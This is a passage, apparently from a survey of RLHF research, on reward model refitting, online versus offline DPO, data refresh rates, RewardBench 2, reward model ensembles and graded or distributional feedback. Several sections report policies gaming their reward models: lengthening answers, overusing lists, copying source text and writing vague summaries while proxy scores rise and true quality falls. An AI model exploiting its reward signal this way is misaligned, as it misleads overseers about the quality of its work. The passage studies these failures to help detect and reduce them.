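The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get some of the benefit from the old comparisons. A reward model that cannot match people's preferences everywhere has to make compromises. Ordinary training makes the compromises that best suit the starting model's responses, and even unlimited comparisons of those responses would not change this. Ackermann and colleagues therefore refit the reward model as the policy moves, giving each old pair the weight

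$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model that wrote the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each response in a pair, the pair counts nine times as much.

Refitting after every update would cost too much, so they trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model, and continued for up to three stages. They also changed the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. These are the win rates against each dataset's reference answers:

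| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With refitting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

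The gains were large on summaries and small on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano instead supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of the improvement may come from changing the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from refitting the reward model. In a separate run with the smallest policy, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Changing the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Refitting the reward model as well gave 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. The change to the penalty alone produced about two thirds of the three-stage gain.

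The weighting was also very weak. Raw weights can vary so much that a few pairs dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become a million times as likely would then count at most 1.4% more. The probability of a whole answer can change by a far larger factor, but even a pair that had become $10^{100}$ times less likely would keep about four fifths of its weight.

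The method requires the probability of each response under the starting model, so it can't be used with many public datasets. With few comparisons, DPO did better than all the reinforcement learning methods, including this one. Reweighting the old pairs also provides no information about kinds of response they don't contain.

### Why offline training lagged

DPO on static comparison data is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Researchers call it offline training because it doesn't use the policy's own responses. In online training, the policy writes new responses during training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two without giving either extra information about preferences. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs from four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's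 helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. A proxy preference model, trained on the same pairs, labelled the online policies' new responses. Both methods used the same loss, which is similar to DPO's.

The online policies generally won more often at a given distance from the starting model and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The difference was largest on summaries and helpfulness. Both kinds of policy eventually over-optimised. The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, as the coverage argument predicts, but training with it still worked better than training on the fixed pairs.

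Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. One was that online training does better because its responses cover a wider range. If so, an offline policy should catch up when it trains on those same responses. They saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on them in their original order reproduced the online result, because the updates were identical. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, although the responses and labels were the same.

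Coverage may still matter despite this result. A shuffled dataset covers the right responses as a whole, but most pairs at any moment come from much earlier or later policies, so the policy mostly trains on the right responses when it is unlikely to generate them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data need to be close to the current policy but don't have to match it exactly.

On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled data came close to online performance. Shuffled data also did about as well as online training with a different loss, which imitates the better response in each pair. When the researchers made the policy about 16 times larger, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training closed more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference for larger models than for the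 770-million-parameter policies in the main experiment.

Training on better responses did not help much either. Offline policies trained on pairs from a finished online policy barely improved on the starting model, even though the online policy wrote much better answers. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, whereas the online policies scored around 50% or slightly below and wrote better answers, so poor ranking doesn't explain why the offline policies failed. Offline training can teach a policy to rank a pair correctly while making both responses less likely. If the preferred response becomes 10 times less likely and the other becomes 100 times less likely, the loss falls, but the policy writes the preferred response less often. The lost probability goes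 to responses that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses became less likely in all their runs, and most sharply in offline ones. Online training corrects the policy on responses it currently writes, so if bad responses become more likely, they soon get compared.

### How on-policy DPO improves its own data

The shuffling test shows that timing matters. Kim and colleagues offer a theory of why, based on how coverage changes during training. Suppose the starting policy writes a particularly good kind of answer 1% of the time. A batch of 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 answers, will contain about 20 of them. If training on that batch raises their share to 20%, the next 1,000 pairs will contain about 400. A developer who kept sampling from the starting policy would need about 20,000 pairs to collect 400.

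Kim and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO moves the policy to a region where its responses cover the best policy's responses better. Let $C$ now stand for their own measure of coverage, $R$ for how far the best policy may lie from the starting one, and $\varepsilon$ for the error that remains. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is about

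$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The offline figure is for the worst case. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about a million comparisons offline and 39,000 on-policy. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100 million offline and 250,000 on-policy. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons needed offline, but in on-policy training it mainly adds to the number needed at the start.

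On-policy training still needs roughly $C$ comparisons in its first batch, so a starting policy that almost never gives a good answer is a problem for both methods. In theory, a developer can avoid this requirement by drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of responses, chosen to be as informative as possible about what people might prefer. Two rounds of training are then enough. But choosing that set requires a separate calculation for every prompt, over all its possible responses.

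In an experiment on Reddit summaries, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with DPO that made five passes over the first round's pairs. The policy trained on the fixed pairs stopped improving after the first pass and sometimes got worse, while the on-policy one did much better. But the on-policy one also saw about five times as many different pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh data from that of more data.

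They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to chat, with ArmoRM labelling the responses. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval started at 32.0%. Three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so it did better than training on fixed data only once it used responses from an updated policy.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about moving the reference point of the KL penalty, as Ackermann and colleagues did. If every round fully optimises the same reward model and measures distance from the previous round's policy, then $K$ rounds have the same effect as dividing the strength of the penalty by $K$. With enough rounds, the policy gives only the top-scoring response to each prompt. REBEL, which moves the reference point this way, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by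 the fifth. The decline is small, and Ackermann and colleagues stopped after three stages in their main experiments. They also found that weakening the penalty in ordinary training helped but did not match their full method.

### How often to refresh the data

Generating new responses after every update slows training, so developers would like to do it less often. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model generated new responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on chat, where an existing reward model called Athene scored the responses. For comparison, they ran GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to each prompt relative to one another.

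| How often the policy behind the responses was updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
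| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step. The refreshed policies scored within the margin of error of each other, and all of them beat the offline policy by several points. The checking program stays accurate however far the policy moves, so reward model errors can't explain why offline training did worse here.

Refreshing mattered more on chat, where it raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 to 30 points over offline training. Refreshing every 5 or 10 steps gave most of the benefit, although the policy refreshed every 10 steps trailed by 7 points on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 100 steps made training unstable, which may be due as much to the size of the dataset as to chat itself. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and the policy went through all of them in 32 steps, so it would have seen each prompt about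 three times before a refresh.

Over-optimisation may also explain part of the gain on chat. Athene tends to give longer answers higher scores, and the policies' answers grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep, and AlpacaEval's score also corrects for it.

Even the offline policies in this experiment trained on responses from their own starting model, so the experiment measures the value of refreshing data that started out on-policy. Many developers instead use public datasets of other models' responses, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that policies trained on those would do worse.

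Training on fresh responses to one kind of prompt did not prepare the policy for another kind. Online training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 34.9, while training on chat alone raised it to 50.4. A policy trained on both at once scored 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. On-policy data cover only the answers a policy gives to its training prompts, so the developer still has to choose prompts that cover the tasks.

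### What a benchmark score predicts about training

A developer who trains against a fixed reward model has to pick one, usually by its score on a benchmark. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to find out how well such scores predict the results of training. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. They cover six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying focused on the question, and ties. The ties questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. In training, such a preference would push the policy towards always giving the same colour.

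Malik and colleagues tested reward models in two ways. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had learned from written examples but not from comparisons. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen responses well, with a correlation of 0.87. In the second, they used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with reinforcement learning:

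| Reward model | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

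The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores are comparable only within a column. Before training, the Tulu model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the final column.

Very bad reward models produced bad policies. Among the nine reward models in the first row, however, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, while the policies trained with them differed by barely 1 point. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score in that row.

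The Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses out of 16, yet they hardly improved the policy. All three had learned from the same comparisons as reward models in the first row, so the coverage of their training data can't explain the difference. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same original text predictor and differ only in their later training. Reward models also slightly favour responses from the model they were built on, but nobody has shown that this causes the problem. The 16 responses a reward model picks from all come from the unchanged starting policy. Training then changes the policy to raise its scores, and two reward models that score the starting policy's responses similarly may reward different changes. The result comes from three reward models and one policy, so it needs repeating with other model families.

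The results for reward models trained on other prompts fit the theory of coverage more closely. These models had the right lineage, but their comparisons came from different prompts than the policy's training prompts, and they lost between 1 and 4 points.

Offline training did well in this experiment. The Tulu developers had trained their model with DPO on the same kind of comparisons, and it scored 60.3, about the same as the best policies trained with reinforcement learning. The comparisons included responses from the starting Tulu model, and Tang and colleagues found that this property helped offline training most. A fixed dataset seems to limit training less when its responses start close to the policy's own.

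### What fresh comparisons leave out

None of these training runs collected new labels from people as the policy changed. Reward models, language models or a checking program judged the policy's new responses, so the runs show the value of applying existing judgements to them. New labels from people would correct a reward model's errors on long summaries or tables, but would not add information that people's comparisons never contained.

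The gold-model experiments leave out hidden context by design, because the gold model and the proxy both receive only the prompt and the responses. With real labels, context can be hidden, and collecting new comparisons would not reveal it. In the Pell Grant example, new comparisons from the same mix of students would favour other content by four to one in every round.

New comparisons don't measure strength of preference either, and the impossibility proof about choosing between skills holds even when a method can request any comparison during training. On-policy data may make this problem worse in practice. As a policy improves, its two responses to a prompt are more likely to be similar, so more of the new labels will record small or doubtful differences.

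## Trials of reward model ensembles

A policy trained against a single reward model can exploit any mistake that model makes. An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response, and developers hope that if one member scores a response too highly, the others won't. The members usually learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds, which set some of their initial weights and the order of the training data.

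Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. A developer can take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

Suppose that five reward models score two answers, and that one of the five wildly overrates answer A:

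| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer B | 1.8 from each | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The mean still ranks A first, while the other two rules rank B first. The drawback of these more cautious rules is that one unfairly low score can make a good answer rank too low.

The members' scores also need a common level. Bradley–Terry training doesn't set one, because adding the same amount to all of a member's scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A member whose scores ran ten points low would therefore supply the minimum every time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

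### How much averaging can remove

Averaging works best when the members make different mistakes. If each of $J$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, then the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bases its analysis on the standard formula for the variance of an average of correlated errors. Averaging five models with independent errors leaves 20% of a single model's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 60% remains ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$), and no number of models can bring it below 50%. Five such models reduce variance as much as 1.67 independent ones, and a thousand reduce it as much as just under two.

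### The founding experiments

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed, and used them to improve a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

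In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean still led to over-optimisation, but selecting by the minimum or with the disagreement penalty prevented it. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as strong, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

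With flipped labels, a policy trained on the reward models' mean score moved towards responses on which the models disagreed, and the variance between their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting level. When training penalised this disagreement, the variance rose by only about 20%.

Random flips are an easy test, though, because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. If human labellers tend to favour long answers, every member trained on their labels can learn the same bias. The five members also started from the same pretrained language model. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already found that disagreement within such an ensemble correlated only weakly with its errors (0.36 at most). They suspected that shared pretraining had made the members too similar.

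Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, which they could group into ensembles whose members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. Two of the tasks, Reddit summaries and helpful chat, used real human comparisons.

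The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on those two tasks. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 new responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

The largest reward models also picked summaries in best-of-N sampling, and an even larger reward model judged how often the picks beat the starting policy's summaries. The win rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining. Because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, the researchers checked the results with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases in which reinforcement learning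 had made the policy worse. A judge trained on the same data as an ensemble can evidently miss some of the errors it shares with the ensemble.

All the ensembles still had serious faults. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of preferred responses and about 8% of rejected ones contained lists, but after training with an ensemble the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

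The ensemble did not detect these changes because every member scored them highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but too little about responses far from the training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same direction.

### Why biased ensembles herd

Suppose a developer draws $n$ reward models independently from a training recipe and fully optimises a policy against their mean score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as $n$ grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy optimised against the average score over all the reward models the recipe could produce. The gap between the two shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many models.

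If the recipe is unbiased, $\bar r$ equals $r^*$ and the policy approaches the best one available. If it is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the one that is optimal under the biased reward. Suppose that every member overrates lists by 0.5, that lists are no better than paragraphs, and that the KL penalty has strength $\beta = 0.1$. Full optimisation multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$, so a policy that started with lists in 8% of its answers would end with them in 93%, however many members with the same bias were added.

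The theorem also helps explain why varying the pretraining was worthwhile. Five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model can average out random variation from fine-tuning, but any quirk of the pretrained model remains in $\bar r$. Using different pretraining runs also averages out some of those quirks, but not quirks that come from the comparisons.

Even for an unbiased ensemble, the guarantee is weak when the KL penalty $\beta$ is small. The proof multiplies the ensemble's error by a constant that can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of a score. With $M = 1$, this is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about five billion at $\beta = 0.1$. Real ensembles may do far better than this worst case, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

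### Averaging under search

Small errors matter more when a developer searches through many responses, because the search tends to select responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the ensemble's errors are roughly normal with variance $v$, and every candidate has the same chance of a given error, the best-looking of $K$ responses has an expected overstatement of at most

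$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

This leaves out any error that applies equally to every response to the prompt, because such an error can't affect the choice. For one model with $v = 1$ and 16 responses, the limit is 2.35. For five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.82, but it rises back to 2.35 if the developer searches through about 100 responses. An unlimited number of such models would lower the limit for 16 responses only to 1.67.

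Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement between members can't reveal an error they all share. If every member overrates lists by 0.5, their scores are the same as if lists really were 0.5 better and the members had scored them correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as people's judgements or a program that checks the answers.

In a small test on school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab used every combination of five evaluators to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 problems. The model that wrote the answers was so weak that only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The average of all five evaluators picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator, which the researchers had chosen using other problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and two more elaborate rules scored between 9.2%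 and 10.8%, and none was reliably better than the average. Using all five evaluators improved on a typical single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

These results agree with those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found little difference between ways of combining scores, with the mean usually doing about as well as any. Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for the cautious rules, but mostly with labels they had corrupted at random. A developer would therefore probably gain more from making the members different from one another than from refining how their scores are combined.

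Even models from different developers can fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models from different families, one of which was the policy itself. The policy's accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first and then fell, while the average verdict kept rising.

### Cheaper ensembles

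Running five separate reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. Ensemble members can instead share most of a network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten scoring layers on top of one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The layers have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, yet they gave different scores to the same benchmark responses. But they all use the same internal representation of a response, so if it omits something, none of the scores can reflect it.

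*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this approach with three others: giving each member its own small set of extra weights throughout the network, switching off random parts of one model to obtain several scores, and mathematically calculating the uncertainty of a single scoring layer. It scores models higher for being confident when they are right and lower for being confident when they are wrong. No method was best in every case, and the size and prior training of the underlying model mattered most. Methods that kept the underlying model fixed did much better when it was already a reward model than when it was a general language model. The study did not train any policies, so it doesn't show which method best limits over-optimisation.

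Another option is to merge several models into one by averaging their weights, as WARM does. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single model, although averaging weights is not the same as averaging scores. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, combine merging with a mixture of experts, a network that contains several versions of some layers and uses different ones for different tokens. They copy those layers eight times, keep one copy always active, train the whole network on comparisons, and then merge the copies back into one.

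With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the best merged version scored 57.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, compared with 54.6% to 55.0% for ensembles of four models and 44.6% for a single ordinary reward model. The single model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the 13-point gain over it is weak evidence of how merging would help a model that performed better.

In reinforcement learning, policies trained with the better merged versions generally had higher gold scores than those trained with ensembles or WARM, though their scores still peaked and then fell. The gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated. Eisenstein and colleagues' trained judge missed some failures because it was set up the same way.

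### Disagreement between models and between people

When a response is unlike anything in the comparisons, the ensemble's members may extrapolate differently, and a wide spread in their scores is a useful warning. A developer could respond by steering the policy away from such responses or by asking people to label them. Evidence that choosing what to label this way makes labelling more efficient is mixed. Gleave and Irving let an ensemble choose 4,096 comparisons to label, each time picking the one its members disagreed about most out of 16 random candidates. The resulting reward model was no better than one trained on random comparisons. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports better results for models that grade the individual steps of a solution. It found that disagreement between members was a useful addition to each model's own uncertainty.

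An ensemble does not make up for missing context, because every member lacks it. In the Pell Grant example, with enough comparisons, every member would learn the same scores, so the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean would all rank the grant information second. More data would shrink the disagreement between members towards zero, even though the students would still be split 80 to 20.

An ensemble could capture some of the missing information if its members were trained on labels from different people or labels made under different instructions. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues' separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models would often rank responses to jailbreak prompts differently. But a developer can build such an ensemble only if the dataset records which labels belong to which group.

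With limited data, disagreement between ensemble members could still correlate with disagreement between people, since the pairs that divide people may also be hard for models to learn. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), disagreement between ensemble members about the expressions in pictures of faces had a correlation of 0.59 with disagreement between the people who had labelled them. The uncertainty of individual members had a slightly higher correlation with the labellers' disagreement, at 0.66. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 for single models on several sets of images.

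Results for text are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues studied the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested whether single reward models score two answers more closely when annotators strongly disagree about which is better. If they did, a small score gap would identify divisive pairs. But when a divisive pair was compared with another pair, the divisive one had the smaller gap only 40% to 49% of the time, which is worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not fix this.

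Language models that act as judges do little better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's possible scores with the spread of human ratings in HelpSteer2. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. Length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified in that dataset, so the judge's uncertainty was least informative about something people often disagree on.

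Detecting these cases would be useful because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores match average human ratings much less closely when annotators disagree. Part of that drop may occur because the averages are less stable when people's ratings conflict.

None of these text studies tested an ensemble of reward models. Gleave and Irving did, but they compared the disagreement among its models with its errors in predicting another model's labels, not with disagreement between people. No published study appears to have directly compared the spread of an ensemble's scores with the spread of several people's labels for the same pairs. MultiPref has four annotators' labels for each pair, so researchers could make this comparison without collecting new data.

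## Trials of richer feedback

An ensemble can't recover information that labellers never gave or that developers discarded, but some of the discarded information would be easy to keep. The Llama team asked annotators how much better the preferred response was, on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the team then treated the top two levels as the same for Llama 3's post-training and dropped the comparisons rated at the lower two.

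### Graded comparisons and ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues turn each grade into a number $z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first response. A tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss is

$$-z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

When $z$ is 1, this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. When $z$ is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and for a tie it is lowest at a gap of zero. The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

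They tested the idea with simulated labels. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the probability that each response would win, and the researchers drew labels from it in more or less detail. If the probability was 0.8, a binary label favoured the first response 80% of the time. A three-level label favoured it 60% of the time and called a tie 40% of the time, which also averages 0.8. They trained small reward models on each kind of label and measured their preference accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench:

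| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The extra detail in the feedback made almost no difference on familiar data but added about 3.5 points on RewardBench, so it helped with coverage. Nearly all of the gain came from allowing ties. However, the simulated grades were designed to be correct on average, which may not be true of grades from people.

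In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend until every pair was a tie, when the models learned nothing. However, ties reduced overconfidence. Without them, the two models' losses against the true probabilities were 1.04 and 6.48, worse than the 0.69 a model would get by always answering 50%. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on training video generators, also reports that Bradley–Terry models often give quite different scores to responses that people consider equal. It addresses this with a loss that explicitly trains the model to predict ties.

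Graded labels do much less to capture strength of preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that if grades average to the share of people who prefer each response, the expected loss is the same as with binary labels. Given unlimited data, both kinds of label would therefore lead to the same reward model, and the benefit of grades is that they are less noisy.

Annotators might instead use the grades to show how strongly they feel, but the scale has a limited range. Suppose the poorer students in the Pell Grant example call the aid information "much better" (a label of 1) and the richer ones call it "slightly worse" (0.25). The average label is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, so other content still scores higher, though the gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.41. The loss also depends only on the average label, so two opposed groups whose labels average 0.5 have the same effect on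 training as a population with no preference.

### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for hidden context, tries to keep the disagreement. It gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and predicts that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

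where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model can also be written this way, with a different distribution whose spread is the same for every response, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. Letting the spread vary requires no new labels. A single pair can't reveal it, because an 80/20 split only fixes the fraction in the formula at 0.84, and a small gap with little spread fits as well as a large gap with a lot. The model has to learn the spread from many pairs. A response that sometimes loses to poor responses and sometimes beats excellent ones probably has a wide one.

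To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

$r^2$ was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons. It fell to 0.53 on the two combined, although the data did not indicate that labellers had used two criteria. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, gave 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness and 0.41 for the two combined. Mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other therefore produced the same value, so a developer needs a comparable dataset to interpret $r^2$.

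Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom end of its spread, the better version preferred harmful responses about half as often as an ordinary reward model did, but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. Scoring by the mean gave no such protection, so the improvement came from treating disagreement as a warning.

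That decision would be wrong in other cases. Students' preferences about Pell Grant information are divided, so a cautious score might penalise it even more than an ordinary score would. Distributional preference learning can detect that some context is missing, but it can't identify that context or determine whose preference should prevail. It also treats the two scores in a pair as independent, even though one labeller with one set of priorities made the judgement.

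*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* supplements comparisons by labeling some of the training responses good, normal or bad. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The labels show how good a response is in absolute terms, which a comparison can't. Adding them changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than a point, which is unsurprising because those benchmarks mostly test ranking.

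### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts, also tried to collect the missing information by asking labellers the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. In one high-value pair (6.34), one response explained common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value pair (0.13), both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative. The labellers estimated informally that naming an amount took them 6–10% longer than choosing alone.

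Training then fits the gap between two scores to the amount $w$ by minimising

$$\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - w\big)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with amounts for every possible pair, this always finds the best available model. It could also help when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting utilities by least squares recovers their average. If students in the college example could report their true utilities, the fitted scores would rank the grant information first. The chatbot would still give both groups the same answer, though, so the missing context would remain a problem.

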